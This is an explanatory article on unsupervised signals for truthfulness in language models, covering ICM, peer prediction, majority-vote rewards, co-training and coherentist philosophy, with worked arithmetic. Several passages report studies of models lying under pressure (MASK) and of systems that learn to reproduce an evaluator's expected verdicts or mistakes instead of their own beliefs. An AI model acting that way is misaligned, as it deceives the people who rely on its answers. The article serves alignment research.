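# Mutual predictability between language models as an unsupervised signal for truthfulness

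## The idea and the concepts it rests on

Mutual predictability measures how well a language model can predict each label or answer in a set from the others. Since 2025, researchers have used it and similar measures to pick out correct answers and to train models without human labels. They assume that true answers help predict one another in a way that false answers mostly do not.

An unsupervised signal for truthfulness would be useful because models can learn from human labels when people are able to check the answers, but otherwise they learn people's mistakes too. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe two ways this happens. A model trained to imitate human text also learns the common misconceptions in it, and a model trained to write what human raters approve of may produce errors that the raters miss. Canavan,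 Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, think both problems may get worse as models take on work that people find harder to judge.

Even accurate labels don't determine which rule a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. Two rules fit those labels equally well: judging whether the code is correct, and predicting whether the engineer would call it correct. The rules give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is the code the engineer needs help with.

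One way around this would be to use what the model already represents. Burns and colleagues tested whether a model's internals can be more reliable than its output by putting several wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading questions made little difference to most of the other models. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a similar gap for factual questions. Across three models, scores computed from the internals were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than scores computed from output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%.

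It is less clear how deep in the model the knowledge lies. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier on the internals of Qwen 2.5 7B scored a hazardous medical case above a benign one 98.2% of the time, whereas the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second measures how many hazards were caught. A model can rank cases well and still put the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered YES to every question about validity and so was exactly 50% accurate. Yet the margin between its scores for YES and NO ranked valid items above invalid ones at 0.887, where 0.5 would be chance. The information was present in the output scores and was lost only in the final choice of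 word. This is encouraging for the methods discussed here, because most of them use output probabilities rather than the model's internals.

### One sum, three solutions

A problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, shows what it means for labels to predict one another. Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and shares the rest among five friends, who get eight each. How many pencils were in each box? One solution multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, adds the 10 that Arnel kept, and divides 50 by ten boxes to get 5. Suppose a second solution leaves out the ten he kept and gets 4, and a third adds 5, 8 and 10, divides by ten and gets 2.3. The task is to mark each solution True or False without an answer key.

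Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right, so at most one of the three solutions can be labelled True. This rule is an example of a logical consistency constraint. It still leaves four possible labellings, because any one of the solutions could be true, or none of them.

Suppose a language model is shown a few dozen labelled solutions to other problems alongside these, and has to guess the label on the solution that gives 5. If the other labels mark sound solutions True and faulty ones False, the model can easily pick up the pattern, and it gives True a high probability. Labelling the solution that gives 4 True would clash with the other labels, because they mark solutions with a forgotten step False. If the other labels came from coin tosses, there would be no pattern to find, and the model's guess would be close to even odds. Labels that track correctness therefore score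 well, although nobody told the model which solutions were correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm based on this idea, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable.

Labels can also be predictable from one another because they follow a pattern other than correctness, such as the length or tone of the solution. If every solution is marked False, each label is trivial to guess from the others. This labeling is a degenerate solution, meaning that it scores well but carries no information. Which pattern the labels follow depends on salience, or how readily the model picks up a feature as the thing it is being asked to label.

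### Models, probabilities and labels

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines pre-training as the first and largest stage of training, in which the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples, and a base model as the result. A base model only continues text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that it may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

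Developers make an assistant by training a base model further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with higher rewards. The reward may come from human ratings or an automatic check. Wen and colleagues mostly start from base models, which keeps the human judgements used in later training out of the labels.

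Few-shot prompting means putting labelled examples in the prompt so that the model infers the task from them, without changing the model. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. In the pencil problem, the few-shot prompt contains the other solutions and their labels, so the guess about one label depends on all the others.

Researchers combine many guesses into one score by adding up their log probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logarithms. If the model gives each of the three pencil labels a probability of 0.9, the total is about −0.32 in natural logarithms. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the total is about −2.08. The labelling with the total closer to zero is more mutually predictable. Log probabilities can also be used to score a single claim. Canavan and colleagues subtract the log probability that the next token is "No" from the log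 probability that it is "Yes".

Golden labels are a benchmark's reference answers. Researchers use them to measure accuracy. They also prompt or fine-tune a model with them to see how well it does with full supervision, and treat that result as a ceiling. The labels can be less reliable than their name suggests. Wen and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps of the arithmetic solutions against the benchmark's own. For Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to choose which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, their golden test labels are majority votes among four people.

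Unsupervised elicitation is the general term for getting a model to use knowledge it already has, without labelled examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supervision in such methods is already in the pretrained model, so the whole pipeline counts as semi-supervised. People also still have to write a description of the task, as Wen and colleagues say of ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short account of the algorithm on Anthropic's alignment blog.

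### Truthfulness, honesty and consistency

Friedl and colleagues formally define truthfulness and honesty for answers to questions about a variable, such as whether the sun shone yesterday. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. An honest answer can therefore be false if the system's model of the weather is faulty. A system can also give a true answer without being honest, for example by repeating whatever its raters expect.

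In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They put models under pressure to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to establish what the models believed. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated positively with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty correlated negatively (−59.9%). A rising score on a test of true answers is therefore poor evidence of honesty. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that when a system is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

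Consistency is a weaker property than either. It means that the answers in a set do not contradict one another, that they follow one rule, or simply that they repeat. A model that gives 4 pencils per box every time is consistent whether or not 4 is correct. But consistency is the only thing a method without reference answers can observe directly. Ren and colleagues rely on it too. They ask each neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and record "no belief" when the replies conflict.

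Inferring truth from consistency requires assuming that stable patterns in a model's answers reflect its beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Training adds another difficulty. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, then a system that performs optimally under that evaluator's reward will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts rather than its own beliefs. The evaluator need not be a person, so replacing human raters with a reward computed from agreement does not avoid this problem, because that reward also makes predictable mistakes.

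### Three kinds of agreement

People in this field use "agreement" for three different comparisons, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In ICM, a single base model labels many different questions, and the labels agree if they fit one rule. They do not have to be the same, and on most datasets they should not be, because some claims are true and some are false.

**Answers of different models.** Peer prediction scores a participant's report by how much it helps to predict another participant's report, with no reference answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models in three roles. The source is the model being scored, the target is the model whose answer is to be predicted, and the expert, which can be much weaker than either, makes the prediction. The source earns credit when the expert assigns the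 target's answer a higher probability after seeing the source's answer.

One answer can help predict another without matching it. In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Many people would say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds one turn. Someone who has worked out 4 can guess that most others will say 3, while someone who says 3 has little reason to expect a 4. A layperson who sees only the answers and these guesses can therefore work out who is better informed, even if that person is in the minority. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this needs strong assumptions, including that people answer honestly and start from the same prior beliefs.

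**Repeated samples of one model.** A single model answers the same question many times, and two answers agree if they match literally. *TTRL* (2025) turns this agreement into a majority-vote reward, giving each sample 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. This kind of agreement is the easiest to compute, but it offers the least protection against mistakes the model makes regularly. If a model wrongly answers 4 pencils per box in 60% of its samples, drawing more samples only makes 4 more certain to win the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general point for questions with two possible answers.

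### Where the idea comes from

The idea that separate sources of evidence can inform one another is older than language models. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, classified university web pages using two views of each page: the words on it and the words in links pointing to it. A classifier for each view labelled new pages to train the other, which made a small set of hand-labelled pages much more useful. Economists studied how to pay for honest reviews that nobody can check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (published in *Management Science* in 2005), proposed peer prediction, which uses one rater's report to update a forecast of another's and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. They argued that paying for simple agreement would backfire, because a buyer who has a bad experience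 with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, and would hide the complaint. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for truth in language models without using labels, with a probe that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. But many features besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation, and in June 2025 Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability in ICM to address that weakness. Qiu, Carroll and Allen applied peer prediction to language models in January 2026.

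## When agreement is evidence of truth

Two models can give the same answer by luck or because something led both of them to it. If the only thing connecting their answers is the fact the question is about, then agreement beyond what luck would produce is evidence about that fact. But a misleading phrase in the question or a mistake in both sets of training data can also connect their answers, and agreement may reflect that instead.

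### Conditional independence

The assumption that rules out other connections is conditional independence. Let A be the claim that a particular answer is correct, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and the second model give that answer. The two are conditionally independent if

P(E₂ | A, E₁) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | not A, E₁) = P(E₂ | not A).

Once we know whether the answer is correct, learning that the first model gave it doesn't change the chance that the second model gives it too.

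This conditional independence differs from plain independence, P(E₂ | E₁) = P(E₂). Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains the difference with two witnesses who have never spoken to each other. Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal, and Helen says that Robert has a gun. Peter's statement makes Helen's more likely, because it raises the chance that Robert is a criminal and therefore that he has a gun. If the statements were plainly independent, neither would help predict the other, and there would be no signal to use. The methods in this field need answers that predict one another while the truth is unknown, but not once it is known.

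The common-cause argument can be made exact if two models' answers are conditionally independent given the correct answer. Mutual information measures how much one answer helps, on average, to predict another. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the two models' answers can't exceed the mutual information between either one and the correct answer. Under this assumption, answers that predict each other well must therefore be at least as informative about the correct answer as they are about each other.

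Sources can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) imagine a murder case with three witnesses. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but if all three witnesses saw only the jacket and inferred the rest, the fit adds no evidence beyond that one observation. Similarly, when a language model labels many related claims, one wrong assumption can produce a whole set of labels that fit together.

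### Two models and four options

Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question with four options, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, each model picks any given wrong option 13.3% of the time. Both are right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and both pick the same wrong option 3 × 0.133 × 0.133 = 5.3% of the time. They therefore agree 41.3% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 36 / 41.3 = 87% of the time.

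The result changes a lot with the way the models make mistakes:

| Accuracy of each model | Errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Independent, evenly spread | 36% | 5.3% | 87% |
| 60% | Independent, all on one tempting option | 36% | 16% | 69% |
| 60% | One model copies the other | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | Independent, all on one tempting option | 16% | 36% | 31% |

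When one model copies the other, their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right. In the last row, agreement is evidence against the answer, because the models agree more often on the tempting wrong option than on the right one. Agreement among more models strengthens the evidence, whether it is for or against the answer. When three models agree, they are right 97% of the time under the assumptions of the first row and 23% of the time under those of the last.

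Agreement can be evidence of truth even when the models are often wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, agreement helps as long as each model does better than random guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options. Two models that are each right 40% of the time would be right in 57% of the cases where they agree. If all the errors fall on one tempting wrong answer, there are in effect only two options, so each model has to be right more than half the time for agreement to help. Partial copying has a milder effect than full copying. If each model is right 60% of the time, and the second copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently with evenly spread errors, their agreed answers are right 68% of the time.

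The tempting option also shows how easily conditional independence fails. Someone who knows the correct answer, but not which wrong option is tempting, can infer from the first model's mistake which one probably is, and so predict the second model's mistake. The answers are therefore not independent given the truth alone, because the wording of the question is a second common cause. On any one question, the first model's mistake doesn't make the second model's mistake more likely.

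### Learning from unlabelled examples

Blum and Mitchell proved that conditional independence also lets a learner train an accurate classifier almost entirely from unlabelled examples. In co-training, each example has two views, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links to it, and either view alone must be enough to determine the label. A pair of classifiers, one for each view, is compatible if they agree on every example that can occur. Unlabelled examples help by ruling out incompatible pairs. Blum and Mitchell point out that if the second view duplicates the first, unlabelled examples may rule out nothing useful, for the same reason that agreement is worthless when one source copies another.

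Their theorem shows that unlabelled data are enough to reach any desired accuracy under three assumptions. The views must be conditionally independent given the label. The second classifier must belong to a class that can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples. Finally, the learner must be given a weak starting rule for the first view, which selects a reasonable share of the examples and finds positive labels somewhat more often than they occur overall.

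The proof uses the weak rule's guesses as labels for the other view. Suppose that 22% of pages are course home pages, as in Blum and Mitchell's data, and that the rule marks every page containing the word "handouts". If the word appears on 5% of pages, and 60% of those are course pages, the rule misses 86% of the course pages and wrongly marks 2.6% of the others. Conditional independence means that, among pages of the same kind, these mistakes are unrelated to the words in the links, so they are random noise for the link classifier. With enough examples, a learner can overcome random noise as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 89%.

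Co-training on real web pages, starting from 12 labelled examples, cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%. The error of the classifier that used only links fell slightly, from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell remark that their theorem suggests why conditional independence is "not really so plausible after all".

*Information Theoretic Co-Training* (McAllester, 2018) works directly with mutual information and does not assume a hidden true label. One network converts a stretch of speech into one of 64 symbols, and another predicts that symbol from an earlier stretch. Training maximises H(z) − H⁺(z | x). The first term is the entropy of the symbols, which is high when many of them are used about equally often. The second is the average negative log probability that the predicting network assigns to the actual symbol. McAllester shows that this difference is a lower bound on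 the mutual information between the two stretches of speech.

The bound doesn't guarantee anything about what the symbols mean. After training, the two networks favoured the same symbol 78.6% of the time. McAllester then used labelled data to match each symbol with the phoneme, or speech sound, it most often accompanied. This matching gave the right phoneme for only 35.1% of the short slices of speech, compared with about 80% for supervised methods. The networks could also have agreed by representing the speaker instead of phonemes, because both stretches come from the same speaker. McAllester prevented this by measuring the variety of symbols within each utterance, so that a symbol standing for the speaker would add nothing to the training objective. This worked because McAllester had identified the unwanted common cause in advance.

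### Estimating error rates without answers

If several raters label the same items, their pattern of agreement can also reveal how accurate each of them is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where the true response may not be available. In their model, as described in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, each item has a hidden true category, and each rater has a probability of giving each possible response to items of that category. The ratings depend on nothing else, so the model assumes conditional independence. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm starts from a guess about the hidden categories, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps.

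The rates at which three raters agree can be enough to work out how accurate each one is. Suppose they label claims True or False, and rater i is right with probability pᵢ whichever label is correct. Let cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for someone tossing a coin. If the raters' labels are independent given the correct label, and raters 1 and 2 agree on a fraction a₁₂ of the claims, then 2a₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂. The same holds for the other pairs. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Two raters wouldn't be enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

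The estimates are too high if some claims are harder for everyone, because the calculation counts agreement due to shared difficulty as skill. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on half the claims and 30% of the time on the other half, or 60% overall. Each pair then agrees on 70% of the claims, and the same calculation puts each rater's accuracy at 82%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this by adding item effects, including difficulty, to a model that had adjusted only for differences between raters.

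In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used 160 prediction-market questions with known outcomes to train methods for combining forecasts from 15 language models. On 94 later questions, the trained combinations had lower squared error than every individual model and every simple average. Douven attributes the benefit of combining forecasts to weakly correlated errors, and distinguishes weak correlation from mere spread among the estimates. But this training requires known outcomes, so a researcher who wants to avoid reference answers can't use it.

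### Which label means true

The three-rater calculation has a second solution. If c₁² = 0.64, c₁ could also be −0.8, which would make rater 1 right only 10% of the time and the other two right 20% and 30% of the time. The agreement rates would be the same, because reversing all the raters doesn't change how often they agree with one another. The four-option example has the same ambiguity. With one tempting wrong option, models that are right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions, and so do models that are right 40% of the time. Their agreed answers are right 69% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second, and the agreement rate can't be used to tell which case applies.

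Mutual information has this symmetry too. Its formula adds up

P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

over every pair of labels x and y, and swapping True and False everywhere only changes the order of the terms. Suppose two models both label a claim True 40% of the time, both label it False 40% of the time, and disagree in each direction 10% of the time. The mutual information is 0.28 bits before and after the swap. It is still 0.28 bits if only one model's labels are the other way round, even though the models then agree 20% of the time instead of 80%. Bovens and Hartmann make a similar point about a witness who always lies. Once a listener knows that the witness is a liar, the reports are as useful as those of someone who always tells the truth.

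Deciding which label means true therefore requires some information from outside the signal, though not much. Blum and Mitchell note that under their independence assumption only four pairs of classifiers are compatible with the data: the correct pair, the correct pair with its labels reversed, and two pairs that give every example the same label. The weak starting rule is enough to identify the correct pair. In Dawid and Skene's model, it would be enough to assume that most raters do better than chance.

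With language models, the label words themselves may indicate which of a labelling and its reverse is the right way round. A base model's training data contains many correct statements labelled "True", so the model may give the two labellings different probabilities, even though their mutual information is identical. A task description or a few labelled examples could also set the direction. None of these guarantees that the labels track truth rather than some other feature, a problem that also affects probes.

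A degenerate solution, such as marking everything False, needs a different remedy. The mutual information between constant labels is zero, so a score like McAllester's does not reward them, whereas the sum of their log probabilities is close to its maximum.

### Coherence and truth

Philosophers had a similar debate about witnesses and beliefs. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each becomes more probable given the rest, which is close to a definition of mutual predictability. Olsson shows that the statements in a congruent set can still be very unlikely to be true together. Suppose that all students and nobody else like to party, that all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and that very few people are both students and in their eighties. Someone claims that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party,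 is in their eighties and watches birds. Each claim is certain given the others, but very few people fit all four. Labels could likewise each be easy to predict from the rest and still form two groups that conflict.

Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story very probable, even if each witness alone deserves little trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his explanation that a false story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices". The arithmetic is the same as for the two models. If there are 1,000 possible stories, and each witness is right only 10% of the time and errs evenly across the false ones, a story that two witnesses agree on is right about 92% of the time. Other things being equal, a matching number from an open-ended calculation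 is therefore better evidence than a matching yes or no.

Lewis insisted that the witnesses be independent. If coherence were evidence without independence, he wrote, "unreliable reporters would be working in the interest of truth" when they met to adjust their stories. This is a serious difficulty for ICM, which searches for labels that fit together. The fit of its final labels therefore can't count as evidence in the way that agreement between independent witnesses does. A defence of ICM has to rest instead on the claim that no false labelling would fit as well. Philosophers call the underlying worry the alternative systems objection: for any coherent set of beliefs, there may be another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.

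Lewis also required each report to have at least a little credibility before anyone compares it with the others. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Olsson proved that Lewis was right, if independence means conditional independence. The proof is short when two witnesses make the same claim. A worthless report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If two such reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities, so it is also the same either way. By Bayes' theorem, the reports then don't change the probability of the claim. For example, two people guessing at random among four options are each right 25% of the time, and they are still right 25% of the time when they agree.

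Olsson thinks Lewis was too optimistic in holding that nobody needs to know how credible the reports are, as long as their credibility is more than zero. The final probability that the reports are true depends on how reliable they were to begin with, so nobody can work it out from coherence alone. A researcher who sees two models agree on nine answers out of ten still needs some idea of how accurate each model is.

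Perhaps the more coherent of two sets is at least more likely to be true, if the sources are equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in a separate proof in 2005, showed that no informative measure of coherence can guarantee even this. Bovens and Hartmann's formula makes it possible to construct an example. Three independent sources each report one claim. Let x be the probability that a source reports its claim when the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so when the claim is true. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three claims are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. After the reports, the probability that all three are true is

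a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Suppose two three-claim stories each have a 10% prior chance of being wholly true. The first has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims. The second has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70% chance of containing three. With good sources (x = 0.1), the first story becomes 92% likely to be true and the second 83%. With poor sources (x = 0.5), the second is more likely to be true, at 35% compared with 31% for the first. A measure that ranks one story above the other on content alone must therefore be wrong for one of these kinds of source. For this reason, Bovens and Hartmann call one set more coherent than another only when the comparison comes out the same way at every level of reliability, which leaves some pairs unranked.

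Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that the results about worthless witnesses don't refute coherentism, because coherentists can accept that individual beliefs have some credibility. They deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof against BonJour in 1997, but later came to think it was mistaken and defended coherentism in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer assumes only that a report has no weight when the second witness fails to back it up, so agreement can still raise the probability of the claim. But a report that is worthless without backing and valuable with it has some value on average, before anyone has heard the second witness. Both replies therefore give individual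 reports some weight, and neither helps someone whose models do no better than chance.

Other defenders accept that coherence gives no guarantee but argue that it is still useful. The same encyclopedia entry reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when there is no more direct evidence. Someone using a language model on questions that people can't check often has no more direct evidence.

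A drop in coherence can also serve as a warning. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulate agents who treat such a drop as a sign that something has gone wrong, even when they can't tell what. Outright contradiction is the strictest case, and there the warning requires no assumption about independence or reliability.

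## How labels that predict one another are found

ICM searches for a labelling of a dataset that scores highly on mutual predictability and logical consistency. A set of 256 examples, each labelled True or False, has about 10⁷⁷ possible labellings. That is too many to try, so the search has to build a good one step by step.

### The score

Let D be a set of N labelled examples, where xᵢ is the text of example i (say, a sum with a proposed solution) and yᵢ is its label. Wen and colleagues define the mutual predictability of the set as

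P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels),

where p is the probability that the base model assigns. Each term needs its own few-shot prompt, which contains the other N − 1 labelled examples, so changing one label can change every term in the sum. The highest possible total is zero.

Another possible score is the probability of the whole labelling, which is the probability of the first label times that of the second given the first, and so on. Qiu and colleagues use the term "coherence" for the logarithm of this product. Coherence scores each label given only the earlier ones, while ICM scores each label given all the others.

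A variation on an example from Qiu and colleagues shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose 10% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else has mustard or relish on burgers and ketchup or vinegar on fries, and each of these four combinations accounts for 22.5% of people. Someone who has mayonnaise on one food always has it on the other, so this pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability, zero. Someone who has mustard on burgers is equally likely to have ketchup or vinegar on fries, and someone who has ketchup on fries is equally likely to have mustard or relish on burgers. Mustard with ketchup therefore gets 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39, even though it is more than twice as common as mayonnaise on both. ICM's score can thus be higher for labels that predict one another even when the model would assign the whole set a low probability. Philosophers similarly dispute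 whether beliefs may all support one another, and some worry that such support is circular.

The other part of ICM's score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ).

Wen and colleagues describe c as a function that checks whether two labels are consistent, which could suggest that c is 1 for a consistent pair. But the score subtracts this count, so c has to be 1 when two labels conflict and 0 when they don't. The sum runs over i and j separately, so it counts every conflicting pair twice. The full score is

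U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much mutual predictability matters compared with contradictions.

People have to supply the rules that define a conflict, such as the one about different answers to the same sum. For the Alpaca comparisons, the rule is that "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" can't both be labeled True.

The rule for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, is more questionable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who tested which parts of ICM matter, explain that this rule comes from the golden labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label. The algorithm therefore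 has to mark all four True or all four False, so if the model strongly favors False for one of them, that can lead the algorithm to mark the other three False as well. ICM isn't fully unsupervised on this benchmark, and its accuracy there may be inflated.

### Four statements about lying and honesty

An example adapted from one by Wen and colleagues shows how the two parts of the score interact. The statements are "lying is wrong", "lying is fine", "honesty is good" and "honesty is bad", and opposite statements must get opposite labels. Suppose that the base model, given the other three labels, assigns each label an illustrative probability of 0.9 in the sensible labelling, 0.6 in its reverse, and 0.95 in the degenerate solution where all four labels are True.

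| Labelling | P | I | U at α = 1 | U at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| Reversed | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| All True | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

The all-True labelling breaks the rule for two pairs, which makes four conflicts because the double sum counts each pair twice. The reversed labelling breaks no rule, and it scores below the sensible labelling only because the base model has learned how people use the words "True" and "False".

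The sensible labelling scores higher at α = 1, but the all-True labelling overtakes it at about α = 18.5. Wen and colleagues start at α = 50, and even α = 20, the lowest value they mention, would be too high in this example. At α = 50, a conflicting pair lowers the score by 2 points, and raising the probability of just one label from 0.90 to 0.94 offsets this.

A penalty this small doesn't reliably prevent contradictions. Wen and colleagues still found many inconsistent labels when their search only maximised U, so they added a step that repairs conflicts directly.

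The result also depends on the rule. If the rule were only that opposite statements can't both be True, marking all four False wouldn't break it. If the model could predict those labels as well as four Trues, this labelling would score highest at every value of α, with no conflict to repair. The rule for arithmetic solutions also allows all-False labels, because all the proposed solutions to a sum can be wrong.

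### The search

Wen and colleagues based the search on simulated annealing, a standard method for problems with too many combinations to check. To avoid getting stuck at the first decent solution, it accepts changes for the worse, often at the beginning and rarely later.

The search starts by giving random labels to about eight randomly chosen examples and repairing any conflicts among them. With no examples in the prompt, the model has too little context to understand the task, and its labels are close to random guesses. But when Wen and colleagues started by labelling every example, either at random or with zero-shot predictions, the search often got stuck near that poor starting point. A few random labels are enough to show the model what the task looks like, and the search can correct them later.

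At each step the algorithm samples one example, which can be new or already labelled. Returning to old examples lets it fix earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones, such as another solution to the same sum, are about 100 times as likely to be sampled as other examples. With one such example among 1,000 candidates, the algorithm would pick it 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. It then puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and chooses the label to which the base model assigns the higher probability.

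Next, the algorithm repairs any conflicts that the new label causes. In the pencil problem, suppose it has wrongly marked the solution that gives 4 as True, and the model now labels the solution that gives 5 as True as well. The consistent options are that only 4 is True, only 5 is True, or neither is. The algorithm computes U for each option and picks the best. If the other labels mostly mark sound arithmetic as True, the best option is probably that only 5 is True, which corrects the earlier mistake.

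The algorithm compares the new score with the old one only after this repair. Otherwise, a correct label that contradicted several earlier wrong ones would incur a penalty for each contradiction, and the search might reject it.

The repair in Wen and colleagues' pseudocode is weaker than the one they describe. It changes labels only if doing so raises U, the same score that can be higher for contradictory labels. Suppose the search had marked all four statements about lying and honesty True, with α = 50. Changing "lying is fine" to False would remove one conflicting pair, but the search would accept the change only if the typical probability of the four labels stayed above 0.94, compared with 0.95 before. A lone False among three Trues could easily lower it by more than that. To keep contradictions out reliably, the repair has to choose a consistent option even when U falls.

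Finally, the algorithm computes Δ, the new score minus the old one. If Δ is positive, it accepts the new label along with any repairs. If not, it accepts them with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on.

### Temperature and weight

At step n the temperature is

T = max(T_min, T₀ / (1 + β log n)).

The starting temperature T₀ is 10 and determines how tolerant the search is of worse scores at the beginning. The cooling rate β is 0.99 and determines how fast that tolerance declines. The lowest temperature allowed, T_min, is 0.01. With natural logarithms, T is 10 at the first step, 3.0 at the tenth, 1.8 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth. Under this formula, the search never gets close to the minimum temperature, so it always has some tolerance for worse scores.

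It needs that tolerance because adding a label tends to lower the score. Every label adds a negative number to the sum, and an empty set has a perfect score of zero. A new label can raise the score only by making the other labels easier to predict or by leading to a repair. The required improvement can be small. In a set of 50 labels that each have a probability of 0.85, a new label with a probability of 0.9 offsets its own negative term if it raises the others' probabilities to about 0.852.

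If a new label has a probability of 0.9, causes no conflicts and leaves the other labels' probabilities unchanged, the search accepts it this often:

| Step | Temperature | α = 50 | α = 30 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 59% | 73% | 81% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% | 8% | 19% |

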